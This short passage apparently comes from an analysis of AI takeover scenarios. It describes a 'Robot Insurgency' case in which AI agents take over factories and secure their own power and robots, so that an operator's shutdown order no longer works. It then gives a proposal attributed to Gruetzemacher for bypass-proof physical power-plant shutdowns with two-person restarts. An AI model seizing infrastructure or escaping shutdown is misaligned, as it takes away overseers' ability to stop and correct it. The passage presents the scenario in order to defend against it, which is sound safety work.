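The situation could be worse than in Case 4. The AI agents in Robot Insurgency had begun to take over factories, and an AI with its own power supply and robots might no longer depend on anything people could switch off. The operator's authenticated order would then be useless, because her switch would no longer cut the AI's power. Gruetzemacher suggests preventing this, for example by giving every large power plant a physical shutdown control that software can't bypass and requiring two people for a restart.
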